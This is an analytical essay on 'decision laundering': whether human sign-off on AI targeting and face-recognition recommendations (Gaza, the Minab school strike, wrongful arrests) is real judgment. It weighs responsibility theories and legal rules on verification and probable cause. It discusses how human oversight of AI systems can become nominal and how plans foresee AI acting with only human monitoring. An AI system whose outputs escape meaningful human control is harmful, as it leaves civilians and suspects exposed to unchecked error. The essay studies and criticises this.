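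The importance of independent information does seem to carry over. The call workers had heard from someone who knew the family, while B., the Israeli officer, had a name and a man's voice. The Allegheny results don't suggest that a person in his position would have caught Lavender's errors.

The value of review would also be harder to measure in war than in court. Courts can see whether a released defendant returns, and police can check an arrested person's alibi and fingerprints, but an army may never learn whether a man it decided not to strike was a militant.

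## Does institutional approval change who decides, or only hide it?

Human review could be worthwhile even where it doesn't make decisions more accurate, if it keeps people in charge of using force. A common proposal based on this idea is that AI that detects threats should report them to the police, a court or an army, which would then decide whether to act. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, recalls contacting the manager of an American military robotics programme, who "was very quick to insist" that a human operator would approve any use of lethal force.

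Critics suspect that the institution may only hide who makes the decision. They call this decision laundering, which means passing a choice through another agent or process so that responsibility appears to lie there.

### The laundering objection

The objection runs as follows:

1. The recommendation fixes the outcome. Once the software has put forward a target or a suspect, the strike or arrest follows.
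2. The approver adds no independent judgment.
3. Other people treat the approval as a judgment anyway.
4. The approval therefore gives the outcome legitimacy and moves the blame to the approver, but the approver did not make the decision.

The argument that human approval hides who decides depends on other people being misled, though critics rarely say so. If the Israeli army had announced that its analysts checked only whether a junior suspect was male, their approvals would have hidden nothing. Instead, the army maintained that the computer's data was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions, according to a commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

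The objection requires both that the recommendation determines the outcome and that the approver adds no judgment. Either can be true without the other. If superiors overrule every refusal, the recommendation determines the outcome even when the approver thinks carefully. An approver who refuses half of all targets by tossing a coin adds no judgment, but the recommendation doesn't determine the outcome.

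A rubber-stamp approval shows that the approver did not decide, but it doesn't follow that the machine did. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack based on real technology. Software gives a man called Christo seven out of ten for his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army, and classifies everyone with seven or more as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score, and commanders quickly sign off. Someone must have chosen seven as the cut-off. If they had chosen eight, the same software and the same hurried analyst would not have marked Christo as an enemy.

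### Where people made the decisive choices

According to the officers' accounts from Gaza, once Lavender recommended a man, the army treated him as a militant, and B.'s 20-second check added no judgment about that. But the army would strike him only if his phone appeared at a known address, the estimated number of civilians there fell within the limit, and an officer picked him from thousands of others. The objection therefore holds for the identification but not for the strike as a whole.

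Commanders made the choices that led from a score to a bombing. The officers said that the army told them to adopt the lists, lowered the threshold when targets ran short and set the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill. The evidence that the army set these civilian limits is now much stronger than the evidence for the 20-second check. According to Ynetnews, the New York Times investigated the army's rules using dozens of military documents and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other sources, over 25 of whom had helped approve strikes.

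The newspaper found that immediately after 7 October, the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Officers could now attack ordinary militants at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when the militants were alone outside, according to GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*. The military also removed a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger, Daily Sabah reports. The military replied that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. The 20-civilian limit matches what the officer A. told Abraham, and it would also have applied to a militant whom an analyst had found without software.

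At Minab, Maven's recommendation repeated an old human classification of the school as military. The reviewers reportedly trusted that classification, so they added no judgment of their own about whether it was correct. Staff working by hand from the same database could still have put the school on a target list. Maven may have influenced when the school was hit, because it recommended the site for the first day.

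The objection applies least to the arrest of Angela Lipps. Police in West Fargo had the same face match and charged nobody, so the match did not determine the outcome. Fargo's detectives chose to treat it as good enough. The objection fits the prosecutor and judge better, since they apparently had only the detectives' evidence. Fargo's police chief cited their approval to vouch for the detectives' work, which he could also have done if a witness had supplied the wrong name.

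### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, give the most precise definition of this kind of evasion. They start from the view that a morally responsible person owes others an account of their reasons. A person or organisation launders its agency when all of these conditions hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It ensures that another process, person or entity plays a causal role in that area.
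3. It implies that this other party's actions have morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the results itself.
5. It therefore fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

In one example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. To avoid a row, she appoints a committee of people she knows to be against the subject, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. In a variation, she knows that any committee would vote the same way, but she appoints one because she believes in departmental democracy. She can then truthfully explain why she handed over the decision.

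An army that expects its analysts to approve nearly every AI recommendation is not necessarily hiding who decides. It would be if it misrepresented the analysts' role. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites a report that an Israeli intelligence source thought it "not feasible at all" for a human to review every AI-generated target. If commanders believed this and still cited human review as their safeguard, they would be hiding who decided. If analysts independently examined each target, as the military says they must, the military was not misrepresenting their role.

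The definition applies whether the other party in the cover-up is a machine or a person. Houston's school district used a company's software to rate its teachers and dismissed many with low ratings. It defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but pupils' progress is different from what an individual teacher contributes. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district used the ratings to avoid explaining its own policy.

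A judge consulted a risk score before sentencing a man called Eric Loomis, then said that his own assessment of the case had led him to a similar conclusion. If he had unknowingly invented his reasons to fit the score, his explanation would have hidden the software's influence. A detective who sees a resemblance only after software has suggested a name could sincerely make the same mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

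A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made fatal errors in the confusion. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

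Elish distinguishes this from scapegoating because the way the system is designed and certified directs blame to the operator even if nobody sets out to find a culprit. She also says it doesn't always happen. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not have known, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already blamed the manufacturer.

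The Minab strike has many features that she associates with crumple zones, including worldwide publicity and a claim by Palantir that there is no evidence its software failed. But the approving commander remains unnamed, so nobody near the end of the process has absorbed the public blame. In Florida, the sheriff's office that ran the face-search system blamed the arrest of Robert Dillon entirely on whoever had treated the result as probable cause. This looks like a crumple zone, but the investigator controlled the arrest and could easily have tested the match, so blaming him is fair even if the sheriff's office shares the blame. B. would fit the concept much better if a court held him solely responsible for strikes on a list that his superiors had told him to adopt.

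### Responsibility gaps and their critics

Some philosophers argue that nobody may be responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn can no longer predict the machines' behavior, so it would be unfair to blame them for it.

Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. The programmers may have warned buyers about the risks, and they cannot foresee everything a learning system will do. The commander does not choose the targets, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, since war can be just only if someone is answerable for the deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) also asks who would end up in court.

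Sparrow thought requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected armies to drop the requirement eventually, because waiting for a person is a disadvantage against an enemy that doesn't wait. He also saw that a version of the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friendly or hostile. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the display is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft.

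*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, offers a rebuttal based on everyday cases. Suppose a driver with epilepsy knows they might have a seizure, drives anyway, and has one that makes the car hit a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment but is responsible for knowingly taking the risk. According to the chapter, the same is true of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knowing that it may kill civilians.

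The two sides disagree most clearly about child soldiers. Sparrow thinks that when child soldiers kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. The chapter argues that we would blame the officer who sent the child to fight. This is more plausible because the officer knew what an armed child might do. The chapter still allows for a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

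In the cases here, people could foresee the errors. By the officers' accounts, the Israeli army had measured Lavender's error rate before it told them to adopt the lists, and Detroit's police chief said openly that face recognition used alone would usually be wrong. No comparable figure is public for the database entries behind the Iran strikes, but target vetting exists because intelligence can be wrong or out of date. It would therefore be a poor excuse for an official to say that nobody could have predicted these errors. As Rubel and colleagues point out, claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a way of laundering agency.

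The approver may still be less to blame than someone who acted without software. The chapter compares a soldier who shoots a terror suspect with a pistol to one who targets the same suspect with a drone but kills the wrong man because the drone is defective. It suggests that most people would consider the second soldier responsible, but less so than the first. It is fair to judge an officer the same way if commanders told the officer to trust a list, but the commanders' responsibility should then be examined too.

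### Many hands

The difficulty at Minab is that too many people contributed. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, which Thompson (1980) described as the difficulty of assigning moral responsibility to any official when many contribute in many ways to a decision. Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that this description covers. In a responsibility void, no one involved is responsible for the outcome. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

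Responsibility for Minab appears to be split among whoever was supposed to keep the database entry current, whoever left the civilian-harm specialists out of the planning, and whoever signed the approval. None of them necessarily knew that the building was a school.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, recommends describing a failure more specifically. For example, it may be impossible to name one person who caused the deaths at Minab, but it should be possible to find out whose job it was to update the entry in 2019. He also rejects the excuse that officials did not foresee a subordinate's exact mistake, if any competent official would expect that kind of mistake.

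Thompson's main example of how not to investigate is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. It deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Its report described management failures in phrases such as "information was not shared", so reformers could not tell whose job to change. Thompson wants independent investigators to identify both individual errors and structural defects, and named overseers to answer for correcting the defects. By this standard, a published Pentagon report on Minab that blamed only "stale data" would achieve little.

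He also warns that leaders who publicly "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that the search for other responsible people often stops. An approver's signature can have the same effect.

### When people blame the machine

People can also use AI as a scapegoat for human choices, and in these cases journalists have done so more than the institutions. The headline of Abraham's investigation called Lavender "the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree", although his own sources described commanders who set the limits and demanded more targets. In *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, Tech Brew wrote that AI seemed to be "essentially running the show" in Iran. The Israeli military and Centcom's commander have insisted that people decide. Blaming the AI and pointing to the analyst who approved its recommendation both draw attention away from the commanders who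 set the terms.

Blaming the software's errors can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes on men at home, and software has wrongly marked 10% of the men. Each strike kills its target and an average of five bystanders. The table compares correcting the software with changing the limit on bystanders.

| Invented example | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% wrongly marked, five bystanders killed per strike | 5,100 |
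| None wrongly marked, army strikes 100 other militants instead | 5,000 |
| None wrongly marked, army carries out 100 fewer strikes | 4,500 |
| 10% wrongly marked, one bystander killed per strike | 1,100 |

In this example, perfect software would prevent between 2% and 12% of the civilian deaths, while a stricter limit would prevent 78%, even with the same faulty list.

The software still matters, because it can make a permissive policy practical. Tech Brew cites a former Israeli chief of staff who said that one AI system could produce around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. If an army allowed 20 civilian deaths per strike, finding 50 targets a year would limit the toll to 1,000 civilians a year. At 100 targets a day, the same rule would permit that many deaths in half a day. So neither the limit nor the AI is the whole explanation.

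### What even a weak approval provides

The strongest defence of passing recommendations through institutions is that even a nominal approval leaves a record and a person to question, and the institutions around it can hear an appeal, compensate a victim and stop using the software. If a machine had detained Angela Lipps on its own, she might have had no detective to sue, no prosecutor to drop the charges and no judge to hear her case. Fargo changed its rules after her arrest, and Robert Williams's lawsuit forced Detroit to change its rules too. Chicago's police abandoned their risk scores, and Plainfield's police could ignore their software's predictions because the software couldn't dispatch officers itself.

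Some of these advantages do not require a human approver. A machine could keep a fuller log than an officer who clicks a button, and a victim could sue the organisation that deployed it. A person adds the ability to explain their reasons and to suffer punishment, which Sparrow argues a machine lacks. The prospect of having to explain a decision may also make approvers more careful, but the evidence for this is weak. Making professional pilots accountable for their use of automation had no significant effect on their errors.

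Critics can reply that these protections come afterwards and help only if someone uses them. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before her lawyer's evidence ended the case. A man killed by a strike can't appeal, and the officers said the army had stopped assessing strikes on junior suspects. The Pentagon still had not published its report on Minab nearly nine months after the attack.

An appeal is also worthless if nobody can change the result. Houston teachers had to sue after their school district told them it would not correct an individual score, even if the information behind it was wrong. A correction would have required paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and might have changed every other teacher's report.

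A nominal approval can make scrutiny less likely. If a police force admitted that software had chosen whom to arrest, a prosecutor would have an obvious reason to ask how often the software was wrong. A detective's signature and a judge's warrant make the same arrest look ordinary. An institution that uses approvals this way would be easier to hold to account if it admitted they were nominal, even if it changed nothing else.

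### When routing makes a difference

Institutional approval changes the decision if someone in the institution can learn something the software did not take into account, can refuse without superiors overruling them, and can get the refusal to the people who would act. West Fargo's police met these conditions when they declined to charge anyone on a face match alone. The reviewers of the gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County looked at the image and cancelled the alert, but this did not stop the armed response.

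Routing a recommendation through approvers can change accountability even if they simply follow it, but only if someone outside the chain of approval obtains the records, questions the people who signed and imposes a remedy. Lipps's lawsuit may lead to this in Fargo, although the city has asked the judge to dismiss it. Minab could become another example if the Pentagon reports who was responsible for which failure and somebody acts on its findings.

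Sending a recommendation through a human approver changes neither the decision nor accountability if approvers have nothing to check it against and nobody examines their approvals later. The officers' account of strikes on junior suspects in Gaza fits this description, though the military disputes it and its records could prove the officers wrong. Even in their account, approval could catch one kind of error. Officers rejected women's names, which gave some protection to women Lavender had wrongly marked but none to men.

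## How does the law treat an approval given without judgment?

Few legal rules mention rubber-stamping. A soldier who approves a strike without thinking, or a detective who adopts a face match without checking it, breaks the law only if they breach another duty, such as the duty to verify a target or to have probable cause for an arrest. Those duties differ considerably between war and policing, and between the United States and Europe.

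### The duty to verify a target

The main rule in war is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

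The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded in a 2005 study that the same duty to verify exists in customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets. Under its 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time shows otherwise.

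"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so no fixed number of minutes is enough in every case. A crew under fire may be able to do very little, while planners with weeks to prepare must do more. The 20 seconds that the Israeli officer B. described are therefore not unlawful in themselves. The duty covers the attack as a whole, so one officer's signature can be a formality if somebody else has properly verified the target, but extra signatures from people who haven't checked don't help to satisfy it. The legality of the identifications in Gaza depends largely on whether the officers' account or the Israeli military's is true.

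Article 50 of the protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 requires them to presume that a building normally used by civilians, such as a school, is not in military use. Neither sets a threshold for doubt. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It is unclear whether a known 10% error rate in a list creates legal doubt about every name on it. But a commander who knows the error rate and has time for another check would struggle to argue that further verification was not feasible.

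Courts judge commanders by what they could reasonably have known at the time. In its 2003 judgment of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". Lawyers call this the reasonable-commander test. The tribunal was considering whether civilian casualties were excessive, but lawyers apply similar reasoning to misidentified targets. A commander who relies on software needs some basis for trusting it, such as tests on similar targets. But if most armies come to accept a tool's output unchecked, a court might start to consider that reasonable.

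Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, apply these rules to software that only advises. They worry that the software's speed and scale, and people's tendency to defer to it, can weaken the judgment the law expects of those who plan and decide attacks. If they are right, having a human make the decision is not enough to establish that an attack was lawful.

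### The UN finding on Minab

The strike on the Minab school led to the most prominent legal finding so far about a failure to verify. A fact-finding mission of independent experts, set up by the UN Human Rights Council, reported on 17 September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime there. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court requires.

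The mission classified the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack, even though the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, because it objected to the choice of target. It found that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was still military went beyond negligence, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*. In its view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

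The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg had instead stressed the old database entry. Both accounts could be true if the entry put the site on the list and the later intelligence made it a more attractive target. In that case the reviewers had a second piece of information, but it was about who was there, not whether the building was a school.

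The US government rejected the finding without addressing verification. A White House spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the investigators had written to Washington three times and received no reply. The report is not binding, though prosecutors could use its findings later.

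A prosecutor would have to prove what particular people knew. Recklessness means being aware of a serious risk and taking it anyway. A reviewer who never looked beyond the database entry may not have known of any particular risk to that building. A commander who knew that staff had not rechecked old entries would be easier to accuse. The Yugoslav tribunal convicted people of recklessly attacking civilians, but the treaty behind the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and many lawyers think recklessness falls short of that. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to that court.

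These rules can make it legally safer for an approver not to look. Someone who opens a recent image, notices a playground and signs anyway has committed a much clearer crime than someone who signs without opening it. The duty to verify should discourage this, but it falls mainly on states and commanders, and breaching it does not automatically make the person who signed a criminal.

### Why weapons rules may miss software that only recommends

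Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines these as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. Lavender and Maven, as described by the people who used them, do not fit that definition because someone had to approve the strike. Even a nominal approval therefore excludes a system from the definition. A definition based on the counterfactual test would treat a targeting system as autonomous whenever its approvers would accept any recommendation. To apply it, however, the armies using the system would have to admit, or investigators would have to prove, that the approvers exercised no judgment.

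The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 leaves a similar gap. It requires reviews to ensure that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The design rule requires that judgment be possible, so a weapon can comply with it even if its operator never refuses a target. The directive doesn't cover software that compiles target lists.

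In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Bloomberg had also seen a revised manual on how the US military chooses targets, which the Pentagon approved without announcement in April 2026. The manual is not classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018.

The new manual says that in current systems "a human initiates actions", and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That change would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The manual also says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". Under human monitoring, there might be no approval to examine, only a failure to intervene. The duty to verify would still apply, but commanders would have to meet it mainly before they switched the system on.

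The same manual warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. It also suggests that AI could corroborate intelligence by comparing data from several platforms, but that would help only if the sources were independent. At Minab, several files copied from one old entry would have matched each other. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with public maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. That would have been more useful at Minab.

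The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply describes current practice and doesn't contradict the manual's account of the future.

International talks have not closed the gap either. On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. An expert group had agreed by consensus on elements for such an instrument on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and some delegations objected to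 the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop".

The expert group may still recommend a binding protocol. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC noted that 163 states had supported a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations. The binding treaty it wants would cover weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly and restrict other autonomous weapons, but would probably not cover decision-support software. Autonomous weapons are already subject to the ordinary law of war, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. That law also applies to attacks planned with decision-support software, and is the most important law for them.

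### Probable cause in Osorio v. Kilmer

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, including arrests without probable cause. Police have probable cause when the facts they know would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. Courts have declined to express this standard as a percentage. If an officer applies for an arrest warrant, a judge decides whether the officer's sworn statement meets it.

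In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered what happens if that statement depends on a face match. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, describes the case in detail. On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his Texas driving licence was fake and refused, and he left. The security cameras had a clear view of his face.

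A few weeks later, detective Ryan Kilmer confirmed that the licence was fake and ran a still of the man's face through a face-recognition system. It returned an old police photograph and a picture from a Facebook profile under a different name. Kilmer accepted the match and, for reasons not on record, decided that the profile belonged to Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man in the police photograph. Judging by the images in the court file, Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but had different head shapes, hairstyles, features and complexions.

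Kilmer's sworn complaint said that he had found the photograph "using investigative tools", compared it with the video and concluded that the men matched. It did not mention face recognition. A court issued a warrant, and police arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, in Florida on 9 January 2025. The authorities took him to Kentucky and held him there until he was released on bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man tried to cash the cheque.

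Osorio sued Kilmer for unlawful arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked the judge, S. Chad Meredith, to rule for him on the pleadings alone, before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

A valid warrant normally defeats a claim of unlawful arrest. The exception is a warrant obtained through deliberately or recklessly misleading statements or omissions, if the rest of the application could not establish probable cause. Meredith found that the exception applied to the case as alleged. Apart from the "investigative tools" and the matching photographs, nothing in the complaint connected Osorio to the bank. Under the department's own policy, a face match could not establish probable cause without further investigation, so Kilmer had been on notice.

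On 6 November, Meredith refused to end the case. He wrote that the Constitution does not allow an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer had cited an earlier case in which an officer was not liable for failing to verify an FBI file's information. Meredith replied that an unchecked FBI file is very different from an unchecked AI result, and that nobody in the earlier case had accused the officer of misleading a judge.

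Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, a court-developed defence that protects officials from paying damages personally unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Kilmer argued that no earlier case had held that relying only on face recognition was unconstitutional. If courts always required a precedent about the same technology, the first officer to misuse each new tool would usually escape liability.

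Meredith found two ways around this. First, earlier rulings already prohibited officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence or securing arrests through recklessly false statements. Second, he held that the violation would have been obvious even without those rulings. He imagined a detective who walks down a street after a bank robbery, asks a Magic 8 Ball (a toy that gives random answers) whether each passer-by is the robber, and seeks a warrant for the first person who gets a yes. He wrote that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but that trusting either without question is not very different in principle.

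### What the ruling leaves open

A good face search is much better than chance, so comparing it to the toy is unfair, but Meredith's argument doesn't depend on that comparison. If an officer would accept any answer, the officer's approval gives the judge no more reason to trust a right answer than a wrong one. This reasoning is close to the counterfactual test.

The ruling is preliminary. If evidence shows that Kilmer did more than Osorio alleges, he could still win immunity. A district judge's decision also does not bind other courts.

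The ruling may be less help to people who do resemble a culprit than it was to Osorio. Kilmer said he had compared the photographs himself, but Osorio looked so unlike the suspect that Meredith could treat the claimed comparison as worthless. With a close lookalike, a detective could compare the images honestly, tell the court about the search and call the comparison corroboration. The ruling's effect will depend on whether courts accept that.

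Other American cases also concern what officers failed to tell a judge. In Robert Dillon's lawsuit over his arrest for the attempted luring in Jacksonville Beach, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the investigator left out the poor quality of the image, Dillon's denial and a search of a number-plate database, which indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the crime. If that is accurate, the investigator looked for independent evidence, found that it pointed away from Dillon and withheld it, which is a worse failure than a nominal approval.

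Cleveland police investigating a February 2024 killing received several possible matches from Clearview's facial recognition software for a man in shop footage, and focused on one man, Tolbert. They got a warrant to search his home without telling the judge about the facial recognition search, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert*. His lawyers argued that the match was like an anonymous tip, which cannot establish probable cause on its own. The trial judge excluded the evidence found in the search, and prosecutors appealed, according to ACLU of Ohio.

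In the autumn of 2026, an Arizona state trooper arrested a man for drunk driving and disclosed in a note that AI had helped write the report, which was based solely on the trooper's own account. The court commissioner said he could not tell which parts the AI had written, could not determine probable cause and released the man, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. Prosecutors later charged the man.

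The commissioner did what a reviewer should do when he refused to sign a document he could not assess. But the trooper had apparently seen the evidence in person, and disclosing the AI delayed the case. Kilmer got a warrant with a vague phrase. If judges react to disclosure but rarely ask about phrases like "investigative tools", officers will learn not to mention AI. Asking on every warrant application whether software supplied the suspect's name would remove much of the advantage of keeping quiet.

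### The European rules

The European Union regulates oversight more directly. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many police uses of AI as high-risk, including face searches and tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the Act mentions by name), interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

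Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks stop the second person from simply signing below the first, though both may rely on the same photographs. The rule need not apply to police, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so the check could be missing where a mistake may lead to an arrest.

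The Act also bars police who search recorded footage from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. Another provision, in force since February 2025, prohibits using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. It exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. This exemption limits the word "solely" more usefully, because it specifies what the human assessment must rest on.

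Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as policing, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore use a program like Lavender without complying with Article 14, although it would still have to obey the law of war.

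Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

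The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges worried that otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

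This ruling is the closest European law comes to rejecting a nominal approval, because it treated the decision as automated even though a bank clerk had signed it. The ruling depends on how much the score influenced the outcome, so a court need not find out what the clerk was thinking. A high agreement rate could be evidence of that influence, but it would not be conclusive.

The SCHUFA ruling does not directly apply to police investigations, because the Law Enforcement Directive governs police data instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Since this wording is so similar to the GDPR's, a court could plausibly apply the SCHUFA reasoning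 to a police score, but police could argue that an investigative lead is not yet a decision.

The court has already ruled on human review in security work, in a 2022 case about the automatic screening of airline passengers' data for links to terrorism and serious crime. It required a person to review each match individually, using clear criteria, before the authorities act on it. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had found at least five in six of the matched people to be wrong matches, so the review clearly made a difference. The court also ruled out self-learning AI that changes the screening criteria without human control, partly because reviewers might be unable to find out why a program had matched someone.

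### What each regime demands of the approver

| Rule | What it demands | Would a nominal approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war, duty to verify | Everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Only if somebody else has verified the target |
| US Directive 3000.09 | A weapon design that allows appropriate human judgment | Often, because the design rule does not depend on each use |
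| US Fourth Amendment | Facts amounting to probable cause, honestly presented | No, if the software's match is the only evidence |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can understand, override and stop | Possibly, if the required safeguards are in place |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | No significant decision based solely on automated processing, unless authorised by law | Uncertain, because the SCHUFA ruling does not directly cover police |

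The law of war and the Fourth Amendment have the strictest written requirements, because both require evidence about the actual target or suspect. They are also the hardest to enforce against an approval given without judgment, since a court usually examines the evidence only after the strike or arrest. The AI Act could prevent harm earlier, but it mostly regulates the conditions for review, and an officer can meet those conditions while approving every recommendation.

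Courts also have trouble telling whether an approver used any judgment. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence in 2016 partly because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the risk score. This kind of counterfactual test relies mainly on the approver's own account.

### Who has been held liable or disciplined

No court is known to have convicted anyone for approving an AI-generated target without judgment, in Gaza or in Iran. The Pentagon has not publicly named anyone as responsible for the Minab strike. The victims' families would also have little chance of winning damages in American courts. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but it excludes claims that arise from combat or in foreign countries.

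The closest precedent, which did not involve AI, is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The strike killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location, and the databases used to check targets did not show the embassy's new address. A committee advising the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor said that the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. The committee also thought it inappropriate to blame senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

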